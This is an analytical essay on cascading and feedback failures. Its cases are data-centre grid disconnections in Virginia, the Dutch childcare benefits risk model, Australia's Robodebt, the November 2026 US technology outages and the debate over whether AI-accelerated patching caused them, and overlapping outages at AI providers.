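Data centres, which train and run AI models and do much other computing, have their own protection settings. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia caused demand on the grid to drop by about 1,500 MW. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that all of the lost demand came from data centres. Their own equipment had detected a voltage disturbance and switched them to backup power; the grid had not cut them off.

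When that much demand disappears, frequency rises because there is too much generation, and voltage rises because the lines carry less power. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but according to NS Energy, they had not anticipated the loss of so many customers at once.

In slides about the event, NERC (2025) describes the data centres' response rule as "3 strikes you're out", because repeated disturbances trigger the switch to backup power. Equipment that automatically tries to restore a faulty line can cause a new disturbance with each attempt, and NERC advised grid companies to consider this when setting up that equipment. Switching early costs the data centre's owner little, while losing power to the servers is very expensive. Power Magazine adds that companies copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites react together. The 2024 event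 was therefore mainly a common-cause failure.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 looked more like a feedback loop. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a line failed and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. This raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW then disconnected in response. The second wave was about 0.37 times the size of the first, which gives the gain for the first reaction, although the investigation is preliminary and the original fault may have caused some of the second wave. There was no third wave. PJM reduced generation and lowered the voltage, bringing supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

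Neither event seriously harmed the grid, but the 2026 event was more than twice the size of the 2024 one, and a gain measured on one morning may not hold when more data centres share the same lines. NERC counted two data-centre losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025.

Regulators have started to respond. In 2025, NERC suggested that grid companies require models of how large customers react to disturbances, and study how much demand a fault could remove, but its binding standards did not cover data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable rules by the end of the year. Those rules will not set how long data centres must stay connected during a disturbance, a requirement PJM expects in 2027. Wind and solar plants had caused similar trouble in the United States, and PJM adopted voluntary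 guidelines for them in 2019.

In these events, the AI industry's data centres disturbed the grid without any AI model having to fail. Even their owners could easily miss the risk, because the backup power worked and the servers kept running.

The Spanish case also suggests a simple way to find response rules before a disaster. Serrano told the inquiry that some of the plants that disconnected in the first seconds on 28 April had also disconnected six days earlier. The panel now recommends that grid companies investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days. A bank could also record how its staff react to each minor fault in its fraud model.

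## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

Public agencies usually do damage much more slowly than Spain's grid failure, which took seconds. During the 2010s, agencies in the Netherlands and Australia wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, and both continued for years after some of their own lawyers had objected. The Dutch agency used a machine-learning model to choose some of the people it investigated. The Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used a fixed rule that required only simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

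### How the Dutch model chose families

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority, investigated how the state administered it. The benefits agency, which was then part of the tax authority, pays in advance based on what parents expect to earn and spend, so it often has to correct the amount later.

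The agency ran a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to catch errors early. The finance ministry described the model in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022). Staff chose the inputs, and the model learned how much weight to give each one from examples of correct and incorrect applications, so the weights changed when the examples did. The model then scored pending payments of childcare and housing benefit. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and only they could cut or stop a benefit.

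The families selected for childcare checks differed sharply from the rest:

| Average | Selected families | All families receiving childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
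| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality and the age of their citizen service number, which indicated how long they had lived in the country. The median age of these numbers was 2 years among the selected families and 28 years overall. LINDA., a Dutch magazine, reports that a higher income lowered the score. For housing benefit, another input was whether the rent was a multiple of ten, probably because staff thought a round number meant the tenant hadn't copied it from the contract.

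The ministry could not say how much any single input raised a score, because the inputs strengthened or weakened one another's effects. It also noted that poorer families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the pattern. But in July 2020 the data protection authority found that the agency's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, according to the technology magazine Computable.

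### From a missing €300 to a lost job

In a hypothetical case, a single mother earns €15,000 a year and her childcare costs €10,000. She receives €9,000 in benefit and must pay the other €1,000 herself. The model gives her a high score, and an official writes to ask for proof of her costs. She can find receipts for only €700 of her €1,000 share.

A proportionate correction would be a few hundred euros at most. But until October 2019, the agency held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. The agency would therefore reclaim all €9,000, 30 times the missing €300.

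The standard plan gives her 24 months to repay, at €375 a month, or 30% of her income. Parents who couldn't afford this could normally ask for a personal plan with lower payments, but not if officials had labelled the debt as due to intent or gross negligence. The agency sometimes assigned that label mainly because a debt was large, so by increasing debts, the all-or-nothing rule also made the label more likely.

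The mother now has a debt she can't pay and no childcare benefit. The agency recovers some of the debt by withholding her other benefits, and she gives up her job to look after her child. If leaving work costs her €5,000 a year for two years, her total loss is €19,000, more than 60 times the original error.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study by the agency, covers what happened to people after the model selected them. The model selected about 93,000 applications, some 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of all those selected. The agency recovered 45% of the childcare benefit on average, and many families lost less than the full amount. But it gave people little help to avoid a cut. In a sample of 600 childcare applications, it wrote to 448 applicants for information and got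 no reply or an incomplete one from 221. It sent a reminder to only 71 of them.

### What the repair has cost

About 70,000 people have come forward as possible victims, and the state has recognised about 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (October 2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The average initial award was about €40,400 at the end of 2025, according to the finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

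By then the state had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery programme. The budget is now approaching €12 billion, or roughly €270,000 per recognised parent, although it also covers children, former partners, old debts and administration. The government will probably miss its target of finishing the financial compensation by the end of 2027, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

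The number of genuine victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 compensated parents had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC also reported that senior officials had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for genuine victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

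In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of the recovery, rejects the claim. She argues that the agency's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She says the only way to find out would be to reassess every parent, which she refuses to do. She does not dispute the delays, and writes that one route for claiming additional damages would have taken another 10 to 20 years if the government had not intervened.

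### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's welfare office pays benefits every fortnight and reduces them when a recipient earns money in that fortnight. But the tax office's figures covered the whole year. Robodebt divided a person's yearly earnings by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. They correctly report no earnings while unemployed, so they owe nothing. Their earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the scheme calculates that the person should have received

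500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight

and that they therefore owe

13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

Averaging would have been accurate for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it. It is inaccurate when earnings are uneven, as they usually are for people who claim benefits for part of a year, because these people have lost a job or work irregular shifts.

Before Robodebt, staff used a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, often by contacting the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the office kept the averaged figure. It could then add a 10% recovery fee, send private debt collectors, or take the money from a tax refund.

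In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A first class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026 a court approved another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million to be shared by about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide. The welfare office had twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action, for more than A$14,000. The new payments are due by the end of 2026, and the government plans to exempt them from tax (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

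### Why the welfare office carried on

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". Its report describes a series of warnings that should have ended the scheme much earlier:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advise that averaging does not fit the law | The government approves the scheme in 2015 without changing the law |
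| From March 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The welfare office does not appeal, and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | The department leaves the advice in draft |
| November 2019 | A test case reaches the Federal Court | The government concedes and stops relying on averaging alone |

The welfare office's decision not to appeal was especially harmful because the tribunal's rulings at this level were not public and did not bind the office in other cases. When the office accepted a loss, it gave up only that debt, but an appeal could have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme.

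If the office had raised the 470,000 debts at an even pace from mid-2015 to November 2019, about 290,000 would have come after the first of those tribunal rulings. The real pace varied a lot, so this is only a rough indication of the delay's effect.

### Multiplying harm and feeding it back

The all-or-nothing rule multiplied the Dutch mother's €300 loss by 30, and the lost job roughly doubled it, to €19,000. A chain like this can ruin a family, but it ends once the family has nothing left to lose, and it does not cause the agency to make a mistake about the next family. The harm would count towards the gain (g) only if it caused new wrongful decisions, or made officials defend the practice that produces them, so that the practice lasted longer.

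Both scandals provide strong evidence of multiplication but weaker evidence of feedback. The best place to look for feedback is the Dutch model's inputs. According to the ministry's list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, these included the applicant's number of outstanding repayment claims in five of the six years from 2014 to 2019. A wrongful repayment claim could therefore raise a family's risk score and bring another check, which might lead to another claim.

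The official figures put a limit on this loop's gain. From 2014 to 2019, officials carried out about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people whom the model had selected. The total was 1.16 times the number of first checks, so the gain would be about 0.14 if every repeat check had resulted from an earlier one. The true gain was probably lower, because a family's circumstances can change and some people were claiming two benefits. But this estimate excludes any extra checks that began elsewhere in the agency.

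Officials could also mark someone for different treatment in future. The agency's 2024 study found that they were more likely to mark people the model had selected than comparable applicants, but that the mark rarely led to another check.

A third possible loop resembles the one in predictive policing. If the model's examples of incorrect applications came mostly from families it had already selected, it would have kept learning to select similar families. The ministry's analysis does not state where the examples came from, but it recommends that future models use random samples or control groups. These would weaken such a loop by including families the model would not have selected.

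Defensive decisions prolonged the harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 and did not report until July 2020. The tax authority ran the model for more than two and a half years of that period. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to the tax publisher Nextens. Palmen was herself one of the officials who warned early on that parents were suffering an injustice, according to NPO Radio 1.

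This would be true feedback only if the growing harm made officials more defensive. It plausibly could, since each additional false debt increases the refunds owed if officials admit the mistake. But in Australia, officials had set aside legal advice before the scheme raised its first debt, when there was nothing to refund. The Royal Commission's evidence therefore fits a failure of damping better than an amplifying loop. Tribunal losses should have led the welfare office to correct its rule, which would have made the gain negative. Because the office treated each loss as an isolated case, the gain stayed close to zero and the scheme kept producing new victims. Harm of this kind grows steadily instead of accelerating, but it can still become enormous, which is a good reason for safety reviews to test whether an institution can still correct its errors.

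Damping eventually helped to end the Dutch model. The agency stopped running it in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle a growing backlog of objections and complaints. This took more than six years, partly because few people objected. The 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections, or about 4%.

### How much of the harm the Dutch model caused

Most of the evidence on the size of the losses supports the objection that Dutch law and policy ruined these families and the model had little to do with it. By January 2024, the state had recognised as victims only about 5,500 of the 80,000 people the model had selected. Even if that number has since doubled, it would be only a quarter of the 44,000 parents recognised today. Officials found many of the others in different ways. In 2014, for example, they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the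 same childminding agency.

A parliamentary committee reached a similar view in December 2020 in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Robodebt also supports the objection, since it created hundreds of thousands of false debts without using machine learning.

The agency's 2024 study also found no sign that officials were harsher towards people the model had selected than towards people they had chosen to check for other reasons. If anything, officials were slightly more likely to phone the model-selected group before making a decision. Two professors reviewed the work, but the agency was investigating itself, and one of its two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. Both groups also faced the same all-or-nothing rule, so although the study shows that the model did not make people's treatment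 worse, the model could still have done harm by selecting who received that treatment.

A family's expected loss is roughly the chance of being checked, times the chance that the official finds an error, times the loss that follows. Law and policy set the size of that loss. The model changed the chance of being checked, and it selected mainly single parents on low incomes, who were least able to cope with a large debt. A demand for €9,000 can ruin someone who earns €15,000 a year, while someone who earns €80,000 can probably pay it.

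The agency also passed the scores to a team that helped decide when to open fraud investigations, and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities. The accounting firm PwC found that using the scores in those inspections did not directly lead to cuts. But a second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, concluded that the model had contributed to unequal treatment and stigma, and that the agency had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

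Law and policy explain most of the size of each loss, and the model helps explain who suffered it. If the agency had reclaimed only the missing €300, the same model would still have been discriminatory, but it would rarely have ruined anyone.

A conventional test of the model would probably have missed the danger, because the same habit that harmed families, cutting benefits over small irregularities, also made the model look accurate. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the applications the model selected. Each of these counted as a success because an official had found something wrong, but the ministry now treats cutting a benefit over "the slightest irregularity" as a sign that the agency was biased against a parent. To find the problem, an assessor would have had to examine how the agency treated a parent who was €300 short.

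## The American technology outages of November 2026

The Dutch and Australian agencies harmed people over years, but in November 2026 several large American systems broke down within about a week of one another. Many people suspected AI. People still dispute one version of that suspicion, which is that AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations broke their own systems while hurrying to fix them.

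| Date | What failed | Cause the operator has given |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email service and others that rely on it, for 23 hours 50 minutes | A hidden defect in a July software fix |
| 13 November | The air traffic control network, which halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. | Two types of router that could not work together, according to the network contractor |
| 16 November | Some transactions at JPMorgan Chase, with delays for customers of other banks | A technical bug |
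| Week of 16 November | An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Disputed |

Microsoft's outage probably did not cause the next one. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, or 11:10 a.m. in New York. The air traffic network became unstable more than four hours later.

### How Microsoft's servers failed together

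People reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through a set of servers called the network gateway. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix written for these servers. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the fix caused lock contention, in which parts of a program queue for something that only one of them can use at a time. Under heavy load, the queue used up a server's memory and processing power. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had load-tested the fix mainly on older, weaker ones. The fix passed and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

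Three things then raised the load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that about 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. On 12 November, American office hours brought the usual peak in traffic. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, describes this combination as within normal operating limits for a gateway without the defect.

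When a server locked up, the gateway sent its traffic to servers that were still healthy. This rule usually limits the harm from a failure, because users of the broken server hardly notice the switch, but it works badly when load causes the failures. The healthy servers received more traffic, hit the same defect and locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of them had stopped responding.

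The process resembles the load-redistribution models used for power grids, and the basic arithmetic is short. If a share f of the gateway is out of service, and the same total traffic spreads evenly over the rest, each remaining server carries

1/(1 − f)

times its normal load. Losing 14% leaves 86% of the servers, so each carries 1/0.86, or 16% more than usual. Losing 80% leaves a fifth of them, and each carries five times its usual load. If the 80% did not include the servers that were already out, only about 17% were left, with nearly six times the usual load.

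The gain, g, also rises as servers fail. A small further loss of Δf adds Δf/(1 − f)² to the load on each remaining server. Suppose that every extra 10% of normal load locks up another 5% of the gateway's servers. Then

g = 0.5/(1 − f)²

| Share of gateway out of service (f) | Load on each remaining server | Gain g in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 times normal | 0.50 |
| 14% | 1.16 times | 0.68 |
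| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.00 times | 2.00 |
| 80% | 5.00 times | 12.5 |

The gain of 0.5 is invented. Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate the real one, because the company has not published how many servers failed in each minute. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact number. A few lock-ups would roughly double in number and then stop if every server were running, but the same few would set off a collapse if 30% of the servers were gone. An engineer who measured the gain on a quiet day would have found it well below 1.

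Extra traffic also raises the gain. If Teams and the American peak had together raised total traffic by half, the gain in the example would have passed 1 with only 14% of the servers missing. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who publicly explained the outage, says in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) that the reduced capacity "had no impact on its own". Even if that is true, the missing servers could still have determined whether the loop died out.

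The outage combined a common-cause failure with a feedback loop. The common cause was a defect on all the servers, and the loop determined how many of them met the conditions that exposed it. Spare capacity would have delayed the collapse, but more servers with the same defect would not have removed the danger.

Microsoft's barriers for keeping a failure in one region from reaching others also failed. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts this among the main causes, alongside the defect and the reduced capacity. Exchange Online had no other route to fall back on because, according to Office Watch, the scale of its traffic prevents it from switching away from this gateway.

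### Why restarting the servers did not help

When engineers restarted a server, waiting traffic overwhelmed it at once. Part of the difficulty was that too few servers were running to share the load. Before the collapse, the gateway had been running on 86% of its servers, each carrying 16% more traffic than normal. To get back to 86% from 20%, it had to pass through levels at which each server would carry far more. Even at 50%, each would have had twice its normal load, plus the traffic that had built up while people couldn't connect. A system like this can run steadily on 86% of its servers and still be impossible to restart one server at a time.

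Operators can either hold back most of the traffic until enough servers are running, or remove the defect so that a heavily loaded server slows down instead of locking up. Microsoft wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code, and started installing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. The company brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe.

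Much of the delay arose because Microsoft's recovery tools were suited to a different kind of failure. When something breaks, software companies usually check their latest change first and undo it. Lamanna said that Microsoft's normal tools for this could not quickly reverse a change several months old. Constantin adds that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. An assessor who asked only whether Microsoft could undo a bad update would have been reassured, because Microsoft could undo recent ones.

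Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it one of the biggest and most public outages in the history of Microsoft 365. Early accounts of it needed correcting within a week. In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters to an assessor because a company can postpone maintenance, but not a fault, when traffic is about to rise. Office Watch had also reported that no email was lost, but Microsoft's final report admits that some messages never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date.

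### The halt to flights

At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November, the network that connects American air traffic control became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, ordered a nationwide ground stop, so aircraft could not take off. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports nearly 10,000 cancelled flights, while Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports nearly 20,000. TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026) reports 18,000 disrupted flights, so Richardson's figure may include delays.

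The explanation for the outage changed several times. That evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash (CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026)). By Saturday, officials attributed the outage to work by L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, on updating old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). A few days later, the FAA said a newly installed router had overwhelmed the network, and the agency stopped installing new ones.

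L3Harris gave its first detailed account on 30 November. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the company found two types of router were incompatible. A recent change of one circuit from copper wire to optical fibre made this worse, and the routers flooded the network with more messages than it could handle. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer to change its software.

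That is probably the best account so far, but the company that gave it has an interest in the answer. HPE, one of the company's suppliers, told Burke that the device HPE had provided "did not fail" and that HPE doesn't make the router that needs new software. According to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told *The Washington Post* that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

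If each stray message led the routers to send more than one further message, the flood was a loop with a gain above 1. L3Harris has not published the message counts needed to confirm this. The ground stop was a form of damping, because it put no more messages on the network and left controllers with fewer aircraft to manage while their communications were unreliable. It also made nearly all the cancellations second-round effects, since the FAA's reaction kept the aircraft on the ground. To account for almost all of the disruption, a threat model would have had to include the ground stop as a deliberate safety measure as well as the faulty routers.

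The decision to stop installing routers prevents a repeat in the short run, but a long pause might lead to more outages. It would keep the old equipment running, and Duffy said that there would be more such outages unless the government upgraded the system. If old equipment fails more often, and each failure leads to another pause, the failures and pauses would slowly amplify each other. L3Harris had already moved more than 70% of the network's planned circuits from copper to fibre, so this cycle would affect less of the network. Nothing published so far suggests that it has begun.

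### One bank's fault and other banks' customers

On Monday 16 November, customers of several large banks reported trouble with their accounts. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) traces the trouble to JPMorgan Chase, whose problems affected people at other banks who were trying to pay its customers or receive money from them. Chase said a technical bug was responsible and ruled out a cyberattack, but it has not said publicly what the bug was.

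The number of banks involved is hard to establish. Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026) lists Bank of America among those whose customers reported problems to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages. Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America was having no trouble with its services. Both can be right, because a Bank of America customer whose payment to a Chase customer doesn't arrive may well assume that Bank of America is at fault and report it.

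Zelle, a payment service that several banks own, was in a similar position. Its operator said the network was fully working and that problems at banks might be delaying payments. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected. This was a cascade, with no sign that the trouble returned to Chase. Complaint counts from such an event would be unreliable data for estimating a gain, because one fault can appear as five separate ones.

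### Whether hurried patching caused the outages

A patch is a change to software that closes a security flaw. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and attackers can use the same models, so organisations have reason to patch quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

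Installing more patches could cause more outages. If one patch in 10,000 caused a serious outage, a company that installed 60 patches a month would have a 0.6% chance of one that month, and a company that installed 1,200 would have an 11% chance. Hurrying increases the risk. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption.

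But a general reason to expect more outages isn't evidence about what caused these ones. The more specific evidence concerns the banks and the NSA. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were behind the outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. This deserves some weight because Warner has access to briefings that reporters don't see. Reuters also quotes an unnamed source at a major bank who said the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches. That fits the explanation, but it is much weaker than saying that a patch caused the failure.

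Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) found that the *Washington Sun* story relied on three anonymous sources and that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Crosscheck rated the story's main claim "misleading" and the broader claim that AI-accelerated patching caused the whole wave "unproven".

The explanation fits some of the outages much better than others:

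- **Microsoft:** The fix dates from July, so November's 1,200 patches can't have introduced the defect. Microsoft tested it under load before release, though on the wrong machines, and has not described it as a response to a flaw that AI found. The outage does show that a fix can do great damage long after everyone has stopped watching it.
- **Air traffic control:** L3Harris was replacing copper wire and old equipment. This was an upgrade that went wrong, and its own account involves no security patch.
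- **The banks:** "A technical bug" is vague enough to include a bad patch. Chase's public statement neither supports the explanation nor rules it out.
- **The NSA:** Warner's office and the agency's official account, as Crosscheck describes it, disagree.

Patching may have contributed to the banking and NSA outages, but it poorly explains the two largest events. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. That counts against a coordinated attack more than against patching, which could put many organisations under the same pressure without one failure causing another. Clayton also said that old computer systems were ageing much faster as computing speeds up. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, similarly expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems while AI keeps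 finding serious flaws in them.

Everyone who has offered an explanation stood to gain from it. Duffy wanted money for new equipment, L3Harris could point to another company's router, and a bank would probably rather blame an industry-wide flood of patches than its own engineers. Chase and the NSA could settle much of the argument by publishing reports as detailed as Microsoft's.

### Counting harm from a correct warning

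In the patching story, the AI finds a real flaw, as its developers wanted, and the harm comes from what people do next. Most threat models assume an AI that malfunctions or helps an attacker, so they would not cover this case.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving it out. The flaw existed before the AI found it, and an attacker might have found it anyway. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that closing a cracked bridge disrupts traffic, but a collapse would be worse. If developers were held responsible for every outage that followed a correct warning, they would have a reason to give fewer warnings.

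The argument supports finding flaws, but it doesn't justify leaving the harm from outages out of the estimate. Patching is a large part of the adaptation that Google DeepMind relies on to limit the harm from a stolen model. If patching prevents 100 units of harm and causes 10, it still strongly damps the harm, but an assessment that assumed the full 100 has overstated how safe the world is. Outages could also offset a larger share of the benefit as the number of patches grows, because finding flaws faster doesn't make testing faster.

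A rough calculation helps to show when hurrying is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that attackers use a flaw during the time that testing its patch would take, and let A be the loss if they do. Let b be the added chance that an untested patch breaks something, and let O be the loss from that outage. Skipping the tests makes sense if

qA > bO

Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that people had publicly disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. If q is 1.4% and an attack does ten times as much damage as an outage, skipping the tests is worth it as long as b is below 14%. That limit is generous, so hurried patching will often be sensible. But the 1.4% covers the whole year, and the chance of an attack during a few days of testing is lower for most flaws and far higher for a few. Bressers advises working out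 which flaws need attention first.

The calculation also includes only the effects on the organisation that does the patching. When a payment from Chase fails, some of the harm falls on customers of other banks. Each bank will therefore tend to skip tests more often than is best for the banks as a group, much as the owners of Spanish power plants protected their own equipment in ways that harmed the grid.

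This is an amplifying loop only if outages also lead to more hurried patching. They could, since a patch that breaks something usually needs another patch, and Reuters reports that banking executives were rushing to deal with patches after the outage. But the loop is probably weak. If 1% of hurried patches break something and each breakage needs five more hurried patches, the gain is 0.05. At that failure rate, the gain would reach 1 only if each breakage needed a hundred hurried patches. Steinhauer expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, which would weaken the loop further. Most of the harm would come from the number of patches in the first round.

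A threat model for an AI system that finds flaws should therefore include the number of patches that its users can test in a month. If a bank can properly test 100 and receives 1,200, it must either install 1,100 without full testing or leave those flaws open. The developer can't hire more engineers for the bank, but it can influence how many flaws arrive at once and mark the dangerous ones more clearly. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems that the patch affects.

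### Rumour and other public reactions

Many people feared that attackers had used AI to take down critical systems. The day before it published Forlini's article, *Fortune* had run a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Microsoft denied that a hack or AI agents had caused its outage, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no indication of a cyberattack on the air traffic network. People had to weigh these denials against official explanations that were changing from day to day.

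Fear can make an outage worse only if it leads people to act in ways that burden the failed service. A customer who hears that banks are under attack and logs in every ten minutes puts more load on the bank's servers. One who phones instead lengthens the queue for people reporting real problems. According to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, the national banking regulator asked lenders about increased communication from customers, but neither Chase nor the regulator has said that worried customers slowed the bank's recovery. Xinhua reports nearly 4,800 complaints about Chase on Downdetector by mid-afternoon, but Downdetector is a separate website, so those complaints put no load on the bank.

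Panic buying mostly can't worsen the technical fault that sets it off. A shopper who buys a month's supply of food because a payment failed doesn't affect the bank's software. Panic buying can still spread, because shoppers who see empty shelves are more likely to stock up, and that would add to the total harm from an outage. Large cash withdrawals would be more serious, since they could strain banks that had no technical fault. Ronald Gestiehr, a wealth manager whom Reuters interviewed, doubted that the outages would affect consumer confidence much.

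Traffic from people and programs still waiting to connect swamped Microsoft's restarted servers, so this reaction to the outage clearly did make it worse. Much of the traffic was probably automatic, because email programs keep trying until they get through. It did not depend on public fear, so calming people would hardly have reduced it. Having programs wait longer after each failed attempt would have helped more.

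One proposed remedy is advance notice of major upgrades, so that the organisations that depend on a system can prepare for trouble. This would suit work like that on the air traffic network. Airlines that knew when a contractor was changing a circuit could have had spare crews ready, or asked for the work to happen overnight instead of near a Friday afternoon. Advance notice would have done little for Microsoft's customers, who would have needed to stay alert from July to November. Attackers can also use notice of a security patch to work out where to look. A supplier could reduce that risk by announcing when a change will happen and which services might stop, while keeping the flaw secret until the patch is in place.

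## Overlapping outages at AI providers and the loss of human fallback

On the morning of 3 September 2026, people had trouble reaching OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok. Outages at one such service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Some businesses keep a second provider as a backup, but Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, pointed out that switching does little good when several fail together.

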